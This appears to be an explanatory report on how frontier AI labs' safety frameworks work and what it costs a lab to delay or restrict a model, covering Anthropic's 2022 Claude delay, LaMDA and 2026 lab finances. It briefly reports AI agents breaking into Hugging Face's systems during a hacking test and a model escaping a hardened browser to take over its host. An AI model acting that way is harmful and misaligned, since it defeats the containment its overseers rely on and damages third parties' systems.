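# Competitive pressure on AI labs' safety commitments: what it costs to hold back a model

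## What do AI labs promise to hold back, and how?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Since 2023, these three and several others have published rules for delaying, restricting or stopping a model that they cannot make safe. A lab that holds back a model loses time or income while its rivals can go ahead, so competition makes these promises harder to keep.

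AI labs sell access to their models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it offered the model first to a limited set of organisations and then to its ordinary customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Those customers were individual subscribers, businesses under contract, and developers who pay to connect their own software to the model.

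A lab uses its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) both to train models and to run them. In training, the lab adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, over weeks or months. Training usually finishes with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever scored well. The lab pays for training before it can sell the model. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, happens each time a customer sends a request, so costs rise with income. Labs also run models for their own staff, often before any customer has access, and a promise about release does not necessarily cover that use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, requires the company to show that its safeguards against misuse are good enough before it deploys a dangerous model externally, but not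 before it uses the model internally or develops it further.

### Forms of holding back

The most drastic step is to stop training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. A lab that does this loses time on that model and probably on later ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Such a pause is almost invisible to outsiders because no product leaves the market. The public knows about this one because OpenAI announced it, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relied on the company's account.

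A lab can also finish a model and delay its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks in which the company put off parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen protections. A lab that delays a release forgoes whatever the model would have earned in that time and may lose some customers to a competitor. Outsiders don't know when the lab would otherwise have released the model, so they can't easily tell a delay for safety from a delay because the product was not ready.

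Restricted release means giving only selected users access to a model or its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI sold Astra widely but at first kept advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. It gave up sales to everyone else who wanted those abilities, including some with good reasons. OpenAI acknowledged, Axios noted, that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. Restricted release is fairly visible because would-be customers know when a lab has turned them away, but the lab decides how much to disclose about whom it let in.

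More often a lab releases the model to everybody and adds safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. This approach lets the lab keep its market, but the safeguards use compute and annoy customers. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. It also estimated that monitoring its own research runs takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Outsiders can test safeguards by trying to break them, but the headline numbers still tend to come from the lab. OpenAI, for example, reported that Astra refused 91.5%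 of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finally, a lab can sell a model but prohibit certain uses of it. OpenAI bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. The lab loses the business of customers who want the prohibited uses, which may be small or very large. OpenAI's rule is public, but it is much harder to check how strictly the company applies it.

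### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules for choosing among these options as its models become more dangerous. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The first version of Google DeepMind's framework dates from 17 May 2024 (Google DeepMind, *The Frontier Safety Framework*).

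The basic design is an if-then commitment, Anthropic's (2026) term for a rule that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the lab must have certain protections in place. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability the lab has described in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because it sets out who does what. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

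Before release, OpenAI first tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, to find out what an attacker could get from the model if its refusals failed. OpenAI treats the score as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, compares the results with two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it makes a new kind of threat possible.

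The last step is to add safeguards or stop. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The panel makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Astra was the first model OpenAI took through the Critical branch. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold for cyberattacks. In further tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. On that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions,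 it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the host computer. OpenAI declared the model Critical on 1 September, judged its new safeguards sufficient, and released it two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

During those four weeks, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and continued other work on it under stricter controls. Whether this met the rule about halting depends on when Astra crossed the threshold and when an adequate standard existed, and OpenAI judged both.

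Labs normally have this much discretion in deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In biology, Anthropic found that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. A lab under more commercial pressure could decide from equally unclear results that its model had not crossed the threshold, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

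Not every framework includes a point at which the lab must stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that existed in December 2025. Nine contained conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, but only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause.

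### Binding promises, goals and conditions

Some statements in a lab's safety framework commit it much more firmly than others.

Some promises are binding, meaning that the lab commits to keeping them whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's promise to put safeguards on a model it rates High before release is nearly as firm, but OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust those safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones.

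A stated goal is weaker than a promise. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with targets such as finding new ways to secure its models against the world's best-resourced attackers. It calls these targets "not hard commitments" and pledges to grade its own progress in public. If Anthropic misses a target, it will be embarrassed but will not have broken a promise.

Other promises depend on competitors. Anthropic's main ones cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or that coincide with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every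 competitor at that level can make such a case, it promises to delay until it matches or exceeds their safety.

Neither promise applies when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is when competitive pressure would be greatest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its conditions do not cover, but it does not commit to it.

Google DeepMind also takes competitors into account when it judges whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that if other publicly available models are as capable and poorly protected, releasing its own probably adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every lab applies it, the least careful lab sets the standard for all of them.

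Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many people mistook the older RSP for an unconditional promise to pause. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

### Who can change the rules, and what enforces them

A lab can rewrite its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, though many of the changes were small. Google DeepMind has revised its framework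 three times and tells readers to expect it to "evolve substantially".

Enforcement has been mostly internal as well. Anthropic's employees can report breaches anonymously, and an outside firm is to check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its own lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and responded to the missed deadline partly by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. Such disclosures are useful, but they depend on the company's willingness to look for lapses. Williams and Freund object that even under the newest policy Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides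 what to redact. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, similarly criticises Google DeepMind's reliance on internal judgment.

Legislators have begun to make safety frameworks mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The duty to comply is important because a developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. The act took effect around the start of 2026, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, and Williams and Freund note that it also calls for quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires frontier developers to create and publish frameworks, Anthropic notes. In the European Union, a code of practice explains how the AI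 Act's safety rules apply to the most capable models. Its signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. According to Marchetti, EU enforcement starts around August 2026.

OpenAI responded to these laws in May 2026 with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, to review the document every year, and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. The document defines harm more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does, counting a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

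Anthropic also keeps a compliance framework separate from its RSP. This arrangement suggests that the legal duty covers only the compliance documents. If so, a lab could loosen its voluntary framework without changing the document it must legally follow. Even in its compliance document, OpenAI itself decides what level of risk is acceptable.

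## What happened when Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022?

In 2022 Anthropic, founded the year before by seven former OpenAI employees, had a working chatbot called Claude but did not release it to the public. The company would not have a safety framework for more than a year. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic introduced Claude in March 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that the wait gave the world a few extra months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in the consumer market.

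### From the first model to the public launch

In April 2022 Anthropic announced $580 million in funding, including $500 million from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, according to Wikipedia. That month Anthropic researchers published a paper on training a helpful and harmless chat assistant from human ratings of its answers, so readers could tell that the company had some kind of conversational model. Employees used an early version of Claude through Slack, a workplace messaging program.

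Accounts differ on when that model was ready. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first Claude "in the spring of 2022". Ben Mann, a co-founder, also says spring. A Reuters report, published by Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), puts the training in "early 2022". TIME magazine's profile of the company, Wikipedia, and Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), a retelling for the Indian magazine Open, all give summer.

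These dates don't necessarily conflict. Engineers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to hold a conversation, then test it, and a company could reasonably call the model finished at more than one of these points. Anthropic had Claude for six to nine months before ChatGPT appeared if the model was ready in spring, or three to six months if it was ready in summer.

Singh writes that Anthropic had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022, and that they discussed on Slack whether to release Claude. Those who wanted to wait worried that if Claude succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots and might spend less time testing them. Amodei shared enough of this fear to keep Claude in-house, and Anthropic continued testing it. Singh wrote this account four years later, in the week Anthropic's shares began trading.

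FTX collapsed on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic gave Claude to selected partners late that year and widened the test in early 2023, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*. This amounted to a restricted release. Anthropic formally introduced Claude on 14 March 2023. By then, according to Singh, the search company DuckDuckGo, the note-taking software company Notion and the question site Quora had been testing it for months. Anthropic opened its own chat website to the public only in July 2023, with Claude 2.

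### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its March 2023 statement, Anthropic wrote that it had put safety research with Claude ahead of public deployment. The passage was about capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at tasks in general. Anthropic generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and it tried to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier abilities at all. It said it had now begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

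By its own account, Anthropic released Claude because other companies had caught up, so the timing depended largely on how the release would affect everybody else. It did not write that Claude had passed a final test or that its researchers had fixed a fault.

Amodei was blunter in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. He called the episode a "one-time overhang", as Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) also reports. He seems to have meant that for a short while Anthropic had something much better than anything the public could use, and that such a gap was unlikely to recur. (Anthropic did restrict another model, Claude Mythos, in 2026.)

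Anthropic had raised the concern about races before Amodei cited it on the podcast. Elsewhere in the 2023 statement, it warned that rapid progress might "trigger competitive races" in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. But Anthropic published that statement three months after ChatGPT came out, when a company without a popular chatbot had good reason to present the lack of one as a choice. It may also have waited for practical reasons, since a lab of 50 people would have struggled to find the compute and staff to serve the general public.

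Some outsiders accepted the company's explanation. In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published "Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals". Costly signals are statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it goes back on them. "Decoding Intentions" used Claude as an example, and argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was then on the board of OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

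The delay was a weak signal to rivals, though. Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Claude in 2022, and Anthropic explained its decision publicly only after the delay was over. Other labs could not have responded to restraint they didn't know about. OpenAI did hear about Claude in November 2022, but apparently as news of a competing product.

### What the delay cost

Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said, "We probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that." OpenAI took the lead with ChatGPT, which had a million users within five days of its launch, according to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Reuters calls it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. No comparable figures exist for Claude, which only a few partner companies were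 testing at the time.

It is harder to say how much of this gap the delay caused. By Amodei's account, Anthropic no longer had a reason to wait after 30 November, because the arms race had begun. Yet the company took another three and a half months to introduce Claude and more than seven to open its own website to the public. Some of that lag probably resulted from the earlier decision, since Anthropic would not have prepared for a launch it wasn't planning. Some of it was due to business strategy. Reuters notes that Anthropic long concentrated on business customers, and an earlier start might not have changed that.

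Anthropic might not have won ChatGPT's audience even if it had gone first. Meta had put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, and the start-up Character.AI opened its own to the public in September. Neither grew as quickly as ChatGPT did, so being early was not enough. Claude may well have been much better than BlenderBot, but Anthropic would have had to run it for tens of millions of people with far less money and compute than OpenAI could get from its backer, Microsoft. Anthropic gave up a chance at the consumer lead in 2022, but nobody knows how good that chance was.

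Funding is a second way to measure the effect of holding back the model. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest more in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion. That was at least 25 times Google's new investment in Anthropic, which was reported in February to be $300 million to $400 million. Anthropic raised another $450 million in May. ChatGPT's success must have helped OpenAI, but Microsoft had been investing in the company since 2019, and Anthropic's biggest investor had just gone bankrupt. ChatGPT took off within weeks of that bankruptcy, so we can't separate their effects using the funding totals. Anthropic still attracted large investments later that year, with Amazon announcing up to $4 billion in September and Google committing $2 billion in October.

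The commercial damage was not permanent. Reuters estimates that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, until a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, improved its position in late 2025. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, and Fortune (2026) judged that it seemed to have overtaken OpenAI. OpenAI disputes the comparison and has told investors that Anthropic overstates its revenue by billions of dollars, because it counts everything customers pay, including the part it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google.

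Anthropic recovered mainly by selling to businesses, while OpenAI still earns much of its revenue from consumers who pay for ChatGPT. Amodei's claim is therefore best supported as he made it, about the consumer market only. Even with this recovery, Anthropic might have grown faster without the delay. A lab with less patient investors might not have had three years to catch up.

### Whether the delay slowed anyone

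Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months". Whether this is right depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer of 2022 and the launch had had the same effect as ChatGPT's, the race would have started three to six months earlier, which is consistent with Amodei's estimate. But if the public had shown little interest, as it did with BlenderBot, there would have been no race to postpone, and holding Claude back would have gained nothing. The estimate is right only if an almost unknown company would have caused roughly the stir that OpenAI did, which is possible but far from certain.

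Evidence also suggests that Claude sped up OpenAI's chatbot release. By 2022, some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, a co-founder, was reportedly building a chat interface separately. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

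If these four people are right, Claude's existence led OpenAI to release ChatGPT about three and a half months sooner, even though Anthropic was holding Claude back to avoid a race. That is roughly as much time as Amodei thinks the world gained. Both estimates can be true because they use different baselines. Anthropic may have delayed the race by a few months compared with releasing Claude in the summer, but hastened it by a few months compared with never building Claude or keeping it completely secret. The estimate of how much sooner ChatGPT launched is also uncertain, because the sources are anonymous and March 2023 was only a date that OpenAI had considered. Without Claude, OpenAI might still have launched before then for other reasons, or it might have launched later.

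A stronger version of this story had already circulated on an AI safety forum. One commenter asserted that Claude's capabilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and guessed that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demo. The commenter gave that guess only about a 30% chance of being right, and it remains unconfirmed. Reuters' sources partly support it, saying that rumours reached OpenAI and made it hurry, but they do not describe anyone there seeing Claude. OpenAI had also started its own chat projects independently.

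Another participant in the same discussion replied by ranking a lab's options from least to most likely to speed up AI development: building nothing, building a model in total secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, showing it off in public, and releasing it. The ranking helps explain why Anthropic's decision disappointed some people who approved of it. The company tried to keep its model quiet, but word got out. The same participant pointed out that OpenAI made the decision to launch ChatGPT and should take responsibility for it.

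The value of the delay also depended on how people used it. Anthropic spent the time partly on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, which it published in December 2022. It would presumably have done much of this work without the delay. Other labs and governments could not use the extra months to prepare, because they did not know a race was about to start.

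No similar lab released a similar model that summer, so nobody can measure the effect of the delay by comparison. The case does refute the claim that unilateral restraint always ruins a lab, since Anthropic survived and prospered, and the claim that one lab's restraint is enough to keep a technology off the market. There is little evidence of how many months the delay gained or how many customers it lost besides Amodei's own estimates. He has an interest in both, because large losses make the decision look principled and a real benefit makes it look worthwhile. He also gave the estimates in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Reuters' four sources are the best evidence from outside Anthropic, but they describe only what OpenAI did.

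### Google and LaMDA

Google's handling of its chatbot model LaMDA is partly comparable. Google presented LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021, about a year before Anthropic trained Claude. Over the next 18 months, it let the public try only a few narrow demonstrations.

Google held back LaMDA partly for safety reasons, since it could state falsehoods fluently and produce offensive text. Other reasons had little to do with safety. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told employees that the company ran more "reputational risk" than a start-up, because people rely on Google for correct answers. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, which people might stop looking at if a chatbot answered their questions. So before ChatGPT, Google lost little by holding back, and may even have protected its income. It did lose Noam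 Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, though, who had worked on LaMDA and wanted Google to release it. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

ChatGPT's release led Google's managers to declare a "code red" within weeks. In February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Bard's publicity material contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, one week after Anthropic introduced Claude.

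The two companies differed in size and had different motives for waiting, yet they stopped waiting at almost the same time. This was probably because ChatGPT had removed Anthropic's reason to wait and made waiting commercially harmful for Google, rather than because both had just finished their safety work. Their restraint did not prevent this because OpenAI, the third leading lab, was free to launch.

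The comparison also affects how far to trust explanations given afterwards. In 2022, Google and Anthropic each had a chatbot that they did not sell, so they would have looked much alike to an outsider. An outsider could not have told from this whether either company was protecting the public or its business, and a company can easily do both.

### Had Anthropic promised not to push the frontier?

The delay also led some people who follow AI safety to expect that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, so that it would never be the company raising the pace. Its early releases fitted that policy. The first Claude came out after ChatGPT, and Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised the largest version as better than its rivals' models on most common tests, and several of these people felt misled.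 Some of them had formed their impression in conversation with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei.

An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2023 replied in an online discussion that there had been no such commitment. The employee wrote that staff had talked about timing releases carefully, but only as general thoughts about strategy. One critic answered that a different employee had privately confirmed that the understanding was widespread in 2022. Others thought the critics had relied too heavily on a few private conversations and one remark in a blog post.

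The published record slightly favours the employee. In its 2023 statement Anthropic wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but it gave this as its reason for not publishing certain research. It also argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic was therefore stating a preference rather than making a promise. But it also wrote on the same page that it had released Claude only once others had nearly caught up, so a reader could easily have taken the preference for a standing policy. It is impossible to check whether Anthropic's leaders went further in private.

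In the same statement, Anthropic said it would soon make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. The Responsible Scaling Policy followed six months later. It allowed Anthropic to release a model more capable than any competitor's if its safeguards were strong enough.

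## What does a delay cost a lab that spends billions on compute?

When Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, it had about 50 employees and nothing on sale. By November 2026 it had signed contracts to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). A lab in this position loses profit when it postpones a model, and it may lose customers to a rival that releases first. Investors and job candidates may also ask for better terms. But the lab owes most of its compute bill whether or not it releases anything.

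### Profit, customers and funding

A new model can raise sales within a few months. OpenAI told investors that its revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion. A person familiar with the matter attributed the growth to demand for its recent models and its business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If OpenAI had released those models a quarter later, it would have missed part of that growth.

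A delay would reduce a lab's revenue as well as postpone it. A model sells best until a better one replaces it, so a delayed model has fewer months of peak sales if the next one arrives on time. The lab may also have to sell it for less, because labs keep cutting prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

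Customers can leave quickly. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage charges, according to the research firm Sacra. A business that pays by usage can send its next request to another lab without canceling anything. Many businesses already use both Anthropic and OpenAI, moving work to whichever has the better new model, and they can move it back just as easily.

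The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of how many customers leave. Anthropic's growth fell to 47%, from 144% the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this was largely because customers preferred rivals' models, including OpenAI's Astra. But Astra came out only in the last month of the quarter, and he notes that demand may also be weaker in summer. Anthropic still added about $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue, against roughly $3.3 billion for OpenAI, though the two companies count revenue differently. A few months with a less popular product seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth without shrinking its business.

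The effect on funding could be larger. Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026 at $83 a share. It raised about $91.6 billion before fees, based on the share counts Anthropic (2026) gave when it set the price and the extra shares Anthropic (2026) reported selling at the close. If a delayed model had made investors pay 5% less, the same shares would have raised $4.6 billion less. No good public evidence shows what discount investors would demand. The discount might depend on the reason for the delay, since a lab that finds a dangerous fault before release could look better run than one that finds it afterwards.

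Labs also pay their staff partly in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. If a delay lowers the value of the shares, the lab has to give out more of them to offer the same pay. Some people also want their work to be used, as the two LaMDA developers who left Google did. Others join a lab because it is cautious, so a delay might help it recruit them.

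### A hypothetical three-month delay

In this example with invented numbers, a lab's existing models earn $2 billion a month in gross profit, meaning revenue minus the extra costs of serving customers. A new model would add $0.5 billion a month, but the lab delays it by three months, and a rival launches a better one in the meantime.

The lab loses three months of profit from the new model at $0.5 billion a month, or $1.5 billion. If the rival also takes 10% of the lab's existing business for a year, the lab loses another $0.2 billion a month, or $2.4 billion, which brings the total to $3.9 billion. If those customers return after three months instead, the second loss falls to $0.6 billion and the total to $2.1 billion.

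| Hypothetical case | Profit missed on the new model | Existing profit lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay, customers gone for a year | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Three-month delay, customers gone for three months | $1.5 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| One-month delay, customers gone for a year | $0.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Three-month delay, no customers lost | $1.5 billion | $0 | $1.5 billion |

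In this example, how long customers stay away affects the cost more than how long the lab waits. Shortening the delay from three months to one saves $1 billion, while getting the customers back nine months sooner saves $1.8 billion. A short delay can therefore cost nearly as much as a long one if a rival launches during it and the customers who leave are slow to return.

The 10% is a guess, but not an extreme one. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, so losing two of them could be enough to reach 10%. Customers could leave even without a better model to move to. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

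The example leaves out funding. A 5% discount on a share sale as large as Anthropic's would cost more than everything in the first row, so the timing of a delay could matter more than its length. The example also leaves out the effect on later models. A lab that postpones a release can still use the finished model for its own research, unless it also stops using the model internally. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research. For a lab that works this way, three months without its best model could delay every later model.

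### Why the lab pays for compute either way

Labs reserve compute years ahead, partly because it is cheaper. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. Rijo quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts. In return for the lower price, suppliers want guaranteed payment. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the company's first filing. About 70% of that sum was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it even if it leaves the chips idle.

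The cost of a delay is the difference between the lab's finances with the delay and without it. The contracted compute payments are the same in both cases, so adding three months of them to the $3.9 billion above would overstate the cost.

The compute contracts do affect how long the lab's money lasts. Suppose the hypothetical lab has $12 billion in cash and spends $1 billion a month more than it takes in. If 10% of its customers leave, the gap grows to $1.2 billion a month, and if nothing else changes its cash lasts ten months. A second lab is identical except that its fixed compute payments are $0.7 billion a month lower. After losing the same share of customers, its gap is $0.5 billion a month, so its cash lasts 24 months. Both labs lose the same profit from the delay, but the first has less than half as long to fix the model or find new funding.

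A lab can recover some of this money by using the reserved chips to test the delayed model, train the next one or serve existing customers. Anthropic was so short of compute in the third quarter that it could presumably have used any spare chips to replace expensive short-term rentals.

Some contracts can also be ended early. SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. This would hardly help a lab that delayed a model by three months, because the notice period is just as long, but it would help one that expected to wait a year.

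### Anthropic's finances

A company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, before it first sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October, and the first amendment followed on 2 November with third-quarter results. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so it is better evidence than an executive's remarks on a podcast, although the quarterly figures are unaudited.

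Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on short-term compute and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity.

The net loss is far larger, at $23.3 billion for the third quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months, but most of it comes from accounting rules. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Sacra's summary of the filing attributes $94.3 billion of the nine-month loss to changes of this kind, which took no cash out of the company.

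Despite a $104 billion loss on paper, Anthropic had no cash burn in at least the first half of 2026, meaning it didn't spend more cash than it took in. Tully notes that it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in that half, which left about $3.45 billion of spare cash for the six months. Over the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

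At the end of September, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Its IPO then raised another $91.6 billion. A delay that cost $3.9 billion would use up less than 2% of the combined cash and IPO proceeds. Even without the IPO or any revenue, Anthropic could have kept spending at its third-quarter rate for nearly two years. It could clearly afford to hold a model back for three months in late 2026, though its owners might not have liked the delay.

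Anthropic will be in a weaker position later unless its sales keep growing fast. It has committed to spend $895 billion, of which $447.5 billion falls due before 2031. That includes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and the rest averages about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion a year, and its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. If a delay in 2028 interrupted the company's growth, it could do much more damage than the same delay in 2026.

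### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted figure, which excludes stock pay and the charitable charges. The fairest comparison is between the two adjusted figures.

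| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Operating result including stock pay | $0.6 billion loss | about $13.5 billion loss |

OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second. The Journal still judged that it "remains far off from profitability" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

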